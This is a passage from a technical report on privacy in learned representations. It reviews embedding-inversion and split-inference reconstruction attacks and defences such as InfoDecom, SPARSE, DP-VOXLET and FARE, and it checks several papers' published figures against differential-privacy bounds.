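| Noise, attack trained on noisy codes | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Noise, codes cleaned before inversion | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Cleaning the codes brought the BLEU score back to 78% of its noise-free level with one encoder and 72% with the other. The cleaning didn't have to be perfect, since the first version of the cleaning network removed only 29% of the squared error for GTR-base. The standard attack had also been recovering more than its low BLEU scores suggest. Its word overlap for GTR-base was still 0.58, so the noise had disrupted the phrasing more than it had hidden the individual words.

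The attack worked on some kinds of text it had not trained on. On medical exam questions, it reached a BLEU score of 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the standard attack. On news articles, which were longer, it reached only 0.08, but the score was just 0.10 even without noise. Doubling the noise without retraining the attack lowered BLEU for GTR-base from 0.49 to 0.40. Even more noise would protect better but make the codes less useful. Wang and colleagues did not test noise calibrated to a formal privacy guarantee.

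### Rebuilding images in split inference

Image systems often share codes because a phone may be too weak to run a large neural network. In *split inference*, the phone usually computes only the first few layers and sends their output, the code, to a server, which computes the rest. The photograph stays on the phone, but early layers keep most of the detail in a picture.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, attacked such codes with the same cycle of guessing, encoding and comparing. Their attacker is the company that runs the server. It knows the phone's layers because it built the whole network. The guesses come from an image generator trained on photographs of other people, so every guess looks like a face. The attack first adjusts the generator's input until the guess's code is close to the stolen one. It then adjusts the generator's internal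 layers in turn, from those that control the overall shape of the face to those that control fine detail. A limit on each adjustment keeps the picture realistic.

The network in the main experiment had six blocks of layers, and the researchers tried three places to split it. The table gives the structural similarity between the original and rebuilt faces, which is 1 for identical pictures. All the pictures were 64 by 64 pixels.

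| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adjustment of pixels (older method) | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Network trained to turn codes into pictures (older method) | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| New attack | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| New attack, generator trained on a different face collection | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| New attack, phone's layers unknown but open to queries | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.393 |

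Splitting the network later gave more protection but made the phone do more of the computation. Testing the late split with only the oldest attack, which adjusts pixels, would overstate that protection, because this attack reached a similarity of 0.310, less than half of what the new attack reached. Keeping the phone's layers secret helped considerably, although anyone who can extract them from the app could use the stronger attack.

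Qiu and colleagues then tested three defences at the early split. Similarity there was 0.945 without any defence. DISCO removes some of the code's channels, each of which maps where one learned feature appears in the picture. It lowered similarity only to 0.922. A defence that trains the phone's layers as a Siamese network, to make the codes harder to invert, lowered it to 0.929. NoPeek, which trains the layers to weaken the statistical dependence between the picture and the code, lowered it the most, to 0.785.

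The study tested DISCO only at a pruning ratio of 0.1, and DISCO might do better if it removed more channels. The study also measured only how similar the rebuilt pictures were to the originals. It did not test whether a face matcher could recognise the person or a classifier could predict their age, and both might still be possible at a similarity of 0.785.

### Removing information before adding noise

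Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, argue that many defences waste noise on detail that the task doesn't need. Their method discards some of that detail first, so that less noise is needed and the task suffers less. It has three steps:

1. The phone splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the strongest ones, which are mostly the low frequencies that carry broad shapes and shading. The standard setting keeps 54.
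2. Training pulls the codes of different pictures closer together, while a second term preserves accuracy on the task.
3. The phone adds Gaussian noise, with its size set by a formula that limits how accurately anyone can reconstruct the picture.

Deng and colleagues removed each step in turn on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. A larger squared error means the attacker's reconstruction was worse.

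| Version | Task accuracy | Attacker's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without deleting frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without pulling codes together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Nearly all the benefit came from deleting frequencies, which raised accuracy by 10.6 points at almost the same reconstruction error. The other two steps made little difference at these settings. The second step may have helped little because training can satisfy its penalty just by shrinking every code, as in the variant of TEMPER described earlier. The formula in the third step then shrinks the noise in proportion, so reconstruction is no harder for the attacker.

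Deleting more frequencies gave more protection but reduced accuracy. With 41 frequencies left, the attacker's error rose to 0.1497 and accuracy fell to 69.1%. With 32 left, accuracy was 36.5%.

Deng and colleagues report that InfoDecom balances accuracy and reconstruction error better than four other defences, including NoPeek. However, they tested every defence against only one attack, a network trained to turn codes into pictures. Qiu and colleagues' attack outperformed a network of that type at every split, so InfoDecom may be less safe than these results suggest.

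The method also doesn't aim to hide attributes. Deng and colleagues define the private information as whether a person can recognise the picture, "rather than a certain attribute". They kept the high frequencies because earlier work showed that neural networks can still recognise faces from them. An attacker's classifier may well infer gender or age from the same detail, even if a person can't recognise the rebuilt picture.

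### The claim that short codes cannot be inverted

Samuelson goes further and argues that no attacker can rebuild the input if the code is short enough. In the proposed method, *compressive anonymisation*, an organisation keeps its data and encoder on its own systems and exports only short codes. The encoder learns to support a prediction task rather than to preserve the input, and no decoder is needed. For pictures of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to two numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the digit with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 92.4% from the raw pixels.

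The proof uses a theorem from topology. If a continuous function maps a region of a high-dimensional space into a space with fewer dimensions, some different inputs must end up at the same point. A neural encoder is continuous, so some inputs share a code, and no function can recover every input from its code.

The theorem rules out perfect reconstruction of every possible input, but a close likeness is enough to violate someone's privacy. For example, halving a photograph's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels maps many pictures to the same result. The theorem therefore applies, but the person in the smaller picture is usually still recognisable.

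The proof also assumes that inputs can vary freely in every dimension, rather than lying on a simpler surface known to the attacker. Photographs of faces do not vary freely, since almost no random grid of pixels looks like a face. Qiu and colleagues' attack uses an image generator to exploit this limited variation.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list of records. Two numbers are enough to give each of a million patients a different code, so an attacker who had the encoder and a list of candidate records could encode them all and look for the match. Samuelson tries to prevent this by keeping the encoder secret and refusing outside queries. Samuelson derives a reconstruction probability of exactly zero for an attacker who has only the codes, but this assumes that the attacker doesn't know the encoder, the type of data or the number of features per record, all of which a former employee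 might know.

#### The reconstruction tests

Samuelson also tested the method on eight datasets, including pictures, credit records and mammograms. The attacker was stronger than the design is meant to resist, because it received matching pairs of codes and original records and could train a decoder on them. The decoder never did significantly better than a baseline that ignored the code and always predicted average values.

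This result is better evidence of a weak decoder than of private codes. The two-number code for a handwritten digit almost always identifies the digit. A decoder could therefore draw the average 3 whenever the code indicates a 3, which must be closer to the original than the average of all ten digits. The decoder in the test did slightly worse than the baseline of always drawing that overall average, so it failed to use information that the code contained. On two other image datasets, it did far worse than the baseline, which it could have matched by ignoring the code.

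#### Attributes fall outside the proof

Samuelson acknowledges that the proof covers rebuilding a whole record but not inferring a single attribute. A separate test of attribute inference again gave the attacker labelled codes. The attacker did significantly better than the baseline on two of the eight datasets. It was 35 points more accurate than the baseline at telling odd digits from even ones, and 40 points more accurate at telling whether a pictured garment was for the upper body. The latter gain was about as large as possible.

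Both attributes follow from the task label (the digit or the type of garment), so this is fundamental leakage, which no useful encoder could have avoided. Samuelson recommends testing any attribute closely related to the task before releasing codes, and removing identifiers that would let an attacker link codes to labelled records.

On the other six datasets the attacker's gain was not significant, but another test casts doubt on that result. In that test, the attacker saw only the server's final predictions. The server computes these from the codes, so the codes must reveal at least as much as the predictions do. On a set of company financial reports, the attack on the predictions beat the baseline by 46 points, while the attack on the codes gained nothing. Unless the two tests used different attributes, the attack on the codes missed a very large leak. On a dataset of songs, the attack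 on the predictions also made a significant gain, while the attack on the codes fell just short of significance. The codes therefore revealed a private attribute in at least four of the eight datasets.

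## Differential privacy and its use on part of a code

Most of the defences so far put no limit on what an attacker they were not tested against could recover. *Differential privacy* requires a system to add randomness to what it releases, which limits how much a release can depend on one person's data, and this limit holds for every attacker. But for a single person's code, it usually takes so much randomness that the code becomes useless, so several designers have tried to randomise only the private part.

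### Randomising one bit

Suppose the clinic asks its patients whether they smoke. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer with probability 25%. This method is called *randomised response*. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker, and the reverse holds for a "no".

*Local differential privacy* turns that factor into a general requirement. Let $M$ be the random process on the phone. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, and any set $T$ of possible outputs,

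$$\Pr[M(x)\in T]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in T].$$

*Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) explains differential privacy as a limit on how well a statistical test can identify which of two inputs produced an output. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and when $\varepsilon$ is zero the output does not depend on the input. Randomised response has an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1 if an answer can be at most three times as likely under one input as under another.

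Seeing the output can therefore change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A "yes" raises the attacker's estimate of the chance that a patient smokes from 50% to 75%, or from 1% to only 2.9%. For any attribute with two values, the best possible balanced accuracy is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in odds | Best possible balanced accuracy |
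|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

The first row matches the limit that Öztürk and colleagues used for "near chance" in their face experiments. By the third row, the guarantee allows almost complete disclosure of gender, although actual leakage may be much lower.

### Central privacy

In the *central* version, an organisation collects the true data and randomises only what it publishes. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

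$$\Pr[M(D)\in T]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies this definition to a collection of codes, where changing one record changes one code.

Central privacy adds much less error than local privacy for the same $\varepsilon$. Suppose 30% of 10,000 patients smoke. With randomised response, about 40% of phones send "yes". The clinic doubles that percentage and subtracts 50 points to estimate the share of smokers, with a typical error of about one percentage point. If the clinic instead collected the true answers and added noise only to the final share, it could meet the same $\varepsilon$ with a typical error of about 0.01 points, because one patient changes the share by only 1 in 10,000.

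Differential privacy applied by a trusted collector doesn't help a customer whose phone sends a face code to the bank, because the bank is the possible attacker. The phone has to randomise the code before sending it, without other customers' data to help hide it.

### What the guarantee covers

The limit holds regardless of attackers' computing power or prior knowledge, even if they know how the method works and the value of $\varepsilon$. It also holds after any later processing that uses only the released output. Cleaning noisy text codes made one inversion attack much more successful, but that noise was not calibrated to a formal guarantee. If it had been, cleaning could have brought the attacker closer to the limit but not past it.

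Differential privacy does not hide facts about the population. The clinic could still learn from randomised answers that smoking is more common among patients with the disease. As in the earlier example, anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis could then guess with 75% accuracy whether that patient smokes, even if the patient never answered the question.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. Jayaraman and Evans describe the basic rule that the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. If a phone answered the smoking question eleven times with fresh randomness, the total $\varepsilon$ would be about 12, and a majority vote over the answers would be right about 97% of the time. The phone can avoid this by storing its first random answer and resending it each time.

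### Why a single code is so expensive to protect

Local differential privacy requires any two photographs to produce similar distributions of codes, even if they show different people, but the bank needs the codes for different people to differ.

Suppose the bank has 1,024 equally likely customers. If the phone's output satisfies local differential privacy, the bank's chance of identifying the right customer is at most

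$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1023}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the bank could correctly identify at most 0.27% of customers. To identify 90%, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 9.1, which would allow an attacker to infer gender with 99.99% balanced accuracy.

The noise also harms easier tasks, because codes have many coordinates. The *Laplace mechanism*, a standard method, adds noise of average size $\Delta/\varepsilon$ to each coordinate, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible sum of absolute differences between the coordinates of two codes. If a code has 64 coordinates between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is 64. With $\varepsilon=5$, the average size of the noise is 12.8 times the whole range of a coordinate.

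Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, measured how much randomisation reduces classification accuracy, using 64-number codes of pictures showing ten kinds of object. Without randomisation, a classifier got 83.7% of the pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing.

| Method | Accuracy, $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
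|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 10.1% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| PrivUnit2, another randomiser | 12.0% | 22.3% | 36.2% |
| PrivUnit2 with reshaped noise | 14.1% | 37.5% | 58.4% |

The last row is the paper's own method. It finds the directions in the code that a public classifier relies on most and stretches the code along them. It then limits the size of the result, randomises it and undoes the stretching, which leaves less noise in those directions. The privacy guarantee still holds because every step except the randomisation uses only public information.

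*Feature-Aware Anisotropic Local Differential Privacy for Utility-Preserving Graph Representation Learning* (2026) also argues that the loss of usefulness is not fixed, and reports the clearest benefit from a similar approach at an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 to 4. Ha and colleagues' results support this, but their best method still lost more than half of the classifier's accuracy at $\varepsilon=5$. The privacy guarantee at that $\varepsilon$ would allow an attacker to infer a two-valued attribute almost perfectly.

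#### Least privilege has the same ceiling

Some researchers hoped that least privilege, under which a code reveals nothing beyond its task label, would be a cheaper alternative. But Stadler and colleagues proved, as mentioned earlier, that local differential privacy implies least privilege. They write the limit as $2^{\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so that $\varepsilon$ is in bits. No input can then produce a code $z$ more than $2^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as the average input does:

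$$\max_x \Pr[Z=z\mid X=x]\ \le\ 2^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Z=z].$$

The right-hand side sums to $2^{\varepsilon}$ over all codes. The maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum on the left, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. The code therefore satisfies least privilege with $\gamma=\varepsilon$. When task labels are uncertain, the least-privilege theorem then limits the code to $\varepsilon$ bits of information about the task.

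The two conditions place the same upper bound on usefulness, but local differential privacy is harder to satisfy. The earlier one-bit encoder, which gives half of all photographs the code 0 and the other half the code 1, satisfies least privilege with $\gamma=1$. It does not satisfy local differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$, because some photographs never produce a 0. Least privilege can therefore allow more useful codes, but its protection is weaker because it limits an attacker's average success over the population, whereas local differential privacy covers every pair of people.

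### Encoding each record separately

Local differential privacy is one way of encoding records so that others can use them safely. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked whether any such encoding could let someone train an accurate model while keeping the original records hidden. In their strict test of privacy, an attacker chooses two records with the same task label, receives the encoding of one, and must say which it was.

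They proved that an encoding fails this test if it supports many unrelated tasks. Suppose 100 models, trained on encoded photographs, each answer a different yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. Two photographs will have different true answers to about 50 of the questions. The attacker runs the models on the encoding and picks the photograph whose true answers match more of the models' answers. If the models' errors were independent, this would work about 93% of the time.

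This argument doesn't always apply to an encoding for a single task. For example, the encoding could replace every photograph with its correct label, making photographs with the same label indistinguishable. But the encoder would already need a way to label every photograph correctly. Carlini and colleagues proved that if an encoding for one task passes the test and is still useful, someone could extract an almost perfect classifier from it. So no useful encoding can pass the test for a task where such a classifier is impossible.

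These results count against a promise made for many split codes, that a recipient can reuse the public part for unplanned tasks without learning anything about the individuals. They don't rule out differential privacy with a moderate $\varepsilon$, which lets an attacker distinguish people's codes to some extent. They also don't show that an attacker can infer a chosen attribute, since an attacker could tell two people's codes apart without learning their gender.

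#### InstaHide

Carlini and colleagues also broke InstaHide, a prize-winning method for encoding training images. InstaHide blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights, and randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. It encodes each private image many times, with a different blend each time.

The attack undoes this in stages:

1. It takes the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the effect of the sign flips.
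2. A neural network learns to tell whether two encodings contain the same private image, and the attack uses it to group the encodings.
3. Each group gives many different blends of one image, which the attack treats as a system of noisy equations and solves for the original.

InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. If the attacker also had the public images, a second attack could usually recover a private image from a single encoding.

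Randomness protects a code only if it makes different inputs produce similar outputs. InstaHide blended images and flipped signs at random, but nobody had shown that this limited what an attacker could learn.

### Randomising only the private part

Randomising a whole code makes it much less useful, so a designer might split the code and randomise only the private part. If the public part were independent of the sensitive attribute, this could give a real privacy guarantee while keeping the code much more useful. But if the public part leaks the attribute, adding noise to the private part won't stop the leak, because an attacker can use the public part alone.

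#### Replacing the private part with a synthetic one

*Decouple-and-Sample* (Singh, Garza and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version for face photographs, called Sanitizer. A split autoencoder turns each photograph into a private part of 8 numbers and a public part of 24. Sanitizer then fits a distribution to the private parts in the dataset, using central differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$. It replaces each person's private part with a random draw from that distribution and rebuilds the photograph.

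The guarantee covers the fitted distribution but not the finished photographs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is not uniform, because the public part can also leak the attribute. Their comparison of three ways to treat the private part suggests that the public part did leak it. The figures are the attacker's accuracy on ethnicity for UTKFace and on gender for CelebA.

| Treatment of the private part | UTKFace | CelebA |
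|---|---|---|
| Replaced with zeros | 49.8% | 71.8% |
| Noise added | 49.1% | 71.3% |
| Replaced with a synthetic part | 47.4% | 69.6% |

Replacing the private part with zeros removes everything it contained, so the leakage in the first row must come from the public part, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ for the private part could have prevented it. On UTKFace, the attacker scored only a few points above the 44% that Singh and colleagues report for guessing without the picture. On CelebA, where always answering "woman" would be right about 60% of the time, the attacker did clearly better than guessing.

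#### Noise aimed at chosen words

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. Its method, SPARSE, lets a user list the kinds of word to protect, such as diseases or names. It compares the codes of sentences with and without those words to find which coordinates the words affect, and adds most of the noise to those coordinates.

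At $\varepsilon=10$, codes protected with SPARSE leaked less sensitive information than codes with ordinary noise and stayed more useful. On one set of sentences, an inversion attack recovered 60.1% of the sensitive words without protection, 22.3% with ordinary noise and 19.3% with SPARSE. On clinical notes, recovery of the patient's sex fell from 88.4% without protection to 43.4% with ordinary noise and 28.5% with SPARSE.

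The formal guarantee is weaker than the name "differential privacy" suggests. SPARSE uses *metric* local privacy, in which the limit loosens as two codes get further apart:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in T]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in T],\qquad d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{m_i+10^{-6}}}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are codes, and $m_i$ is the sensitivity SPARSE assigns to coordinate $i$. Suppose two codes differ by 0.05 in one coordinate and $\varepsilon=10$. If $m_i=1$, the distance is 0.05 and the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. If $m_i=0$, the distance is 50 and the limit is $e^{500}$, which is too large to provide any protection.

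Tsai and colleagues argue that the guarantee is comparable to that of ordinary noise up to a constant factor. With the value of $10^{-6}$ they use, that constant can reach 1,000, and it multiplies the exponent. SPARSE therefore guarantees little in practice for any coordinate that its training failed to identify as sensitive.

The measured protection also depends on the attack. Without noise, vec2text recovered more sensitive words than a simple network that predicts which words are present (60.1% against 53.2%). With SPARSE at $\varepsilon=5$, vec2text recovered 4.3% and the simple network 17.6%. SPARSE only partly protects words the user didn't list. When it protected a weekday name, leakage of that name fell by 76%, leakage of words with similar meanings by 46%, and leakage of unrelated words by 12%. Tsai and colleagues warn that the method could create a "false sense of security".

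#### Noise on the speaker vector

Voices seem better suited to this approach, because a listener doesn't need the speaker's identity to understand the words. Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026), in *DP-VOXLET*, add calibrated noise to the speaker part of a split voice code and leave the content part unchanged:

1. An encoder splits the recording into a content part and a speaker vector.
2. A second encoder compresses the speaker vector into a shorter code.
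3. If the length of this code is greater than a limit $U$, the system shrinks it to $U$.
4. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma=U/\mu$ to each coordinate.
5. A decoder turns the noisy code back into a plausible speaker vector, and a synthesiser combines it with the content part.

The compression is there because synthesisers tend to produce garbled speech when someone adds noise directly to a speaker vector.

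*Gaussian differential privacy* uses the privacy parameter $\mu$ instead of $\varepsilon$. It requires that telling which of two speakers produced a recording be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. Privacy is perfect when $\mu=0$.

The guarantee applies to pairs of speakers whose recordings have exactly the same content part. To extend it to real speech, Ngong and colleagues assume that nobody can identify a speaker from the content part better than by chance. They call this "impossible to prove" and accept that any leak would weaken the protection. However, they conclude from their experiments that leakage is minimal in practice.

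#### Measured error rates below the guaranteed minimum

We can test that conclusion against the published results. To tell the two normal distributions apart, the best attacker puts a threshold halfway between their means. Both kinds of error then have probability $\Phi(-\mu/2)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If the guarantee covers the released speech, no attacker can have an equal error rate (EER) below this value.

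The measured figures in the table come from Ngong and colleagues, who used the 2024 VoicePrivacy benchmark. The two columns of minimum EERs were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper.

| $\mu$ | Word errors | Measured EER | Minimum EER, $\Phi(-\mu/2)$ | Corrected minimum, $\Phi(-\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.0% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 34.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
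| 1 | 3.1% | 37.3% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 36.8% | 40.1% | 30.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 42.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 46.0% |

(The paper gives the minimum for $\mu=1$ as about 35%, but its own formula gives 30.9%.)

The last three measured EERs are below the first minimum. Too little noise may explain part of the discrepancy. Setting $\sigma=U/\mu$ would be right if two codes could be at most $U$ apart, but two codes of length $U$ that point in opposite directions are $2U$ apart. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, also limit the length of speaker vectors, and set their noise using twice that limit. With a maximum distance of $2U$, the noise used here gives a privacy parameter of $2\mu$ and a minimum EER of $\Phi(-\mu)$. The last two measured EERs are still below this minimum.

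The most likely reason is that the content part reveals something about the speaker. Reducing $\mu$ from 2 to 0.1 made the noise 20 times larger but raised the EER by only 7 points. At $\mu=0.1$, the noisy speaker vector contains almost no information about who was speaking, so the attacker must have been using something else. The system is designed to preserve pitch and timing, both of which can identify speakers. Real recordings by two people also differ in their content parts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

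Chance could explain some of the gap, since Ngong and colleagues ran each setting only once. With the benchmark's 997 same-speaker pairs, an error rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and probably more because the pairs come from only 29 speakers. Chance could explain the 2.9-point shortfall at $\mu=0.2$, but it less easily explains the 4.8-point shortfall at $\mu=0.1$. A software error is also possible. DP-VOXLET's true EER may be lower still, because the test used the benchmark's 2024 attacker and competitors later lowered the EERs of other systems by at least 7 points.

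#### Randomising everything except the words

*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) avoids relying on the content part by adding noise to the content features as well as the pitch. Ngong and colleagues report that the method's EER stayed below 20% and that it needed a much larger privacy budget. Tsaprazlis and colleagues point out that its guarantee applies to each short slice of sound, so the total $\varepsilon$ grows with the length of the recording.

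Tsaprazlis and colleagues instead discard the content features. Their system transcribes the recording, then synthesises new speech from only the transcript and a randomised speaker vector for the voice. The original pitch and timing can therefore reach the new recording only through that vector.

They tried two ways of randomising the voice, and one of them, adding noise, worked badly. The attacker's EER came close to chance only when $\varepsilon$ was below about 2,600, a value far too large to give a meaningful guarantee, and they suspect that even this protection came from the synthesiser breaking down. With $\varepsilon$ near that value, when all recordings had the same text, an attacker who wrongly accepted 1% of different-speaker pairs could still match 20% to 30% of same-speaker pairs.

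The other way was to pick a real voice from a public pool of 527 donors. The probability of choosing a donor is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\times\text{cosine similarity to the speaker}\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, even a donor identical to the speaker would be only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with the opposite vector. The EER stayed at chance up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 100, and word errors stayed below 8% at every setting. A designer can therefore choose a small $\varepsilon$ without losing much, because the synthesiser always gets a natural voice and the listener doesn't need it to resemble the original.

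If the system picks a new donor for each recording, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up across a speaker's recordings. Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoid this by reusing one donor per speaker, which requires a private list of each speaker's donor.

Unlike the strongest attackers in the voice competitions, their attackers did not retrain on anonymised speech. This limits what we can conclude from the measured EERs, but it doesn't affect the guarantee for the speaker vector, which holds for any attacker. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the transcript, and Aggazzotti and colleagues had already matched speakers by their words alone.

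The bank can't use the same approach, because it can't verify a customer from a face code that could equally well belong to a stranger. The approach suits a voice assistant because the assistant still works when a stranger's voice reads the request.

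## Bounds that hold for every attacker on a fixed encoder

Local differential privacy removes so much useful information because its guarantee covers every pair of people. A designer can instead seek a weaker guarantee by calculating how well the best possible attacker could do, on average, against one finished encoder and one population. Unlike a test, this *certificate* also limits attackers nobody has tried. But it covers only the information it was calculated for, such as a sensitive attribute or the pixels of a photograph, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

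### Counting who gets each code

Jovanović and colleagues built their method, FARE, for fairness, where a company that publishes codes may want to guarantee that no classifier trained on them treats two groups very differently. They measure the difference in treatment by the *gap*, which is the difference between the shares of the two groups that a classifier labels "yes". The classifier with the largest gap is also the best attacker on group membership. Its gap is twice its balanced accuracy, minus 1, so a limit on either quantity also limits the other.

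FARE allows the encoder only a short list of possible codes, called cells. Here is an example with three:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The best attacker answers "man" for cell 1, "woman" for cell 3 and either for cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 55%, and the largest gap is 0.10.

A designer has only a sample, so FARE must allow for bad luck in the counts:

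1. It estimates how common each group is and allows for error in that estimate.
2. For each cell, it calculates the largest share that either group could plausibly have, given the counts.
3. It averages these limits over the cells, giving common cells more weight, and adds a margin for error in the weights.

Steps 2 and 3 use separate data that the encoder was not trained on. The error probabilities add up to 5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

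Suppose men and women are known to be equally common, and steps 2 and 3 each use 2,000 people whose counts match the table exactly. The certificate would then be about 60% balanced accuracy, or a gap of 0.20, which is twice the true gap. With 200,000 people in each step, it would be about 55.5%, or a gap of 0.11.

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts records by a series of questions and gives all records in the same final group the same code. Jovanović and colleagues used it on health records to hide whether patients were over 60 while predicting how ill they were. The predictions were 79.3% accurate. The measured gap between the age groups' predictions was 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1, which means no attacker could infer age group from the codes with more than about 70% balanced accuracy. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same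 codes, and all stayed below the limit, including the half trained to make the gap as large as possible.

#### Why the list must be short

Allowing more codes improved the predictions but weakened the certificate. These results are for the settings that favoured accuracy:

| Maximum number of codes | Task accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
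| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The measured gap fell while the certified gap more than doubled. The measured gap comes from a classifier trained on the task, not on the attribute, so its fall doesn't show that the extra codes were harmless. Some of the increase in the certified gap may be real leakage, and some comes from having fewer people in each cell.

Twenty codes are enough for the clinic but too few for the bank. Suppose the bank used 1,000 codes and its sample had 50 people in each, exactly half of them women. The sample would show no leakage, but FARE's method could certify only that attackers stay below about 77% balanced accuracy. Even 1,000 codes are too few to tell a large bank's customers apart.

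### Five requirements for a certificate

Jovanović and colleagues list five things that a practical certificate must do:

1. It holds with high probability for the sample the designer actually has, not just on average over possible samples.
2. It holds for a sample of limited size, not just as the sample grows without end.
3. It makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed.
4. It covers every classifier that a recipient might train.
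5. It gives a number on real data, and the number rules something out.

Many earlier papers prove a limit that depends on the best possible attacker, then train a small network to stand in for that attacker. The theorem is correct, but nobody can calculate the limit for an ordinary neural encoder, and the trained network's score can be too low by an unknown amount. These papers fail the second requirement, and usually the fifth.

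#### A guarantee from information theory

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, train codes to hide an attribute and withstand small malicious changes to the input. For a two-valued attribute, they prove the same limit on every attacker that Zhao and colleagues proved. The limit depends on how much uncertainty about the attribute remains once the code is known.

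The theorem meets the third and fourth requirements, since it makes no assumption about the data and covers every attacker. But training only approximates the remaining uncertainty with a network that predicts the attribute, so the guarantee has the same weakness as the earlier one. The theorem also does not account for sample size.

The limit on attackers' accuracy would be of little use even if the remaining uncertainty were known. On CelebA, privacy training at the strongest setting reduced the measured accuracy of gender inference from 81% to 57%, and accuracy on the task, detecting gray hair, from 91% to 81%. Yet the limit for gender inference is about 81% even when the code contains no gender information. The theorem therefore could not distinguish perfect protection from no privacy training, and the 57% is evidence only about the attackers that were tried.

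#### Confidence in the wrong attacker

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. Its method, FRG, trains an encoder on one part of the data and an attacker on the resulting codes. It then measures the attacker's gap on fresh data and calculates a confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval exceeds the largest acceptable gap, FRG returns no encoder.

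This works with ordinary neural encoders, which FARE does not allow. But the proof assumes the best possible attacker, which Luo and colleagues approximate by training one. The confidence interval accounts for an unlucky sample but not for a trained attacker that is too weak. For example, if a linear attacker were trained on the earlier three-bit code, whose parity reveals an attribute, the measured gap would be close to zero. A large sample would then give a guarantee with very high confidence, even though the code reveals the attribute completely. Luo and colleagues considered known upper bounds that do not need a trained attacker, but found them too loose to be practical.

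Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features*, put the attacker's weakness into the formula. They consider features released with Gaussian noise and bound the smallest average squared error with which anyone could predict the attribute:

$$\text{best possible error}\ \ge\ \text{error of the trained attacker}-\epsilon_C-\epsilon_A.$$

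The term $\epsilon_C$ accounts for the limited sample and is easy to bound. $\epsilon_A$ is the gap between the best attacker of the chosen type, such as a linear one, and the best attacker of any type.

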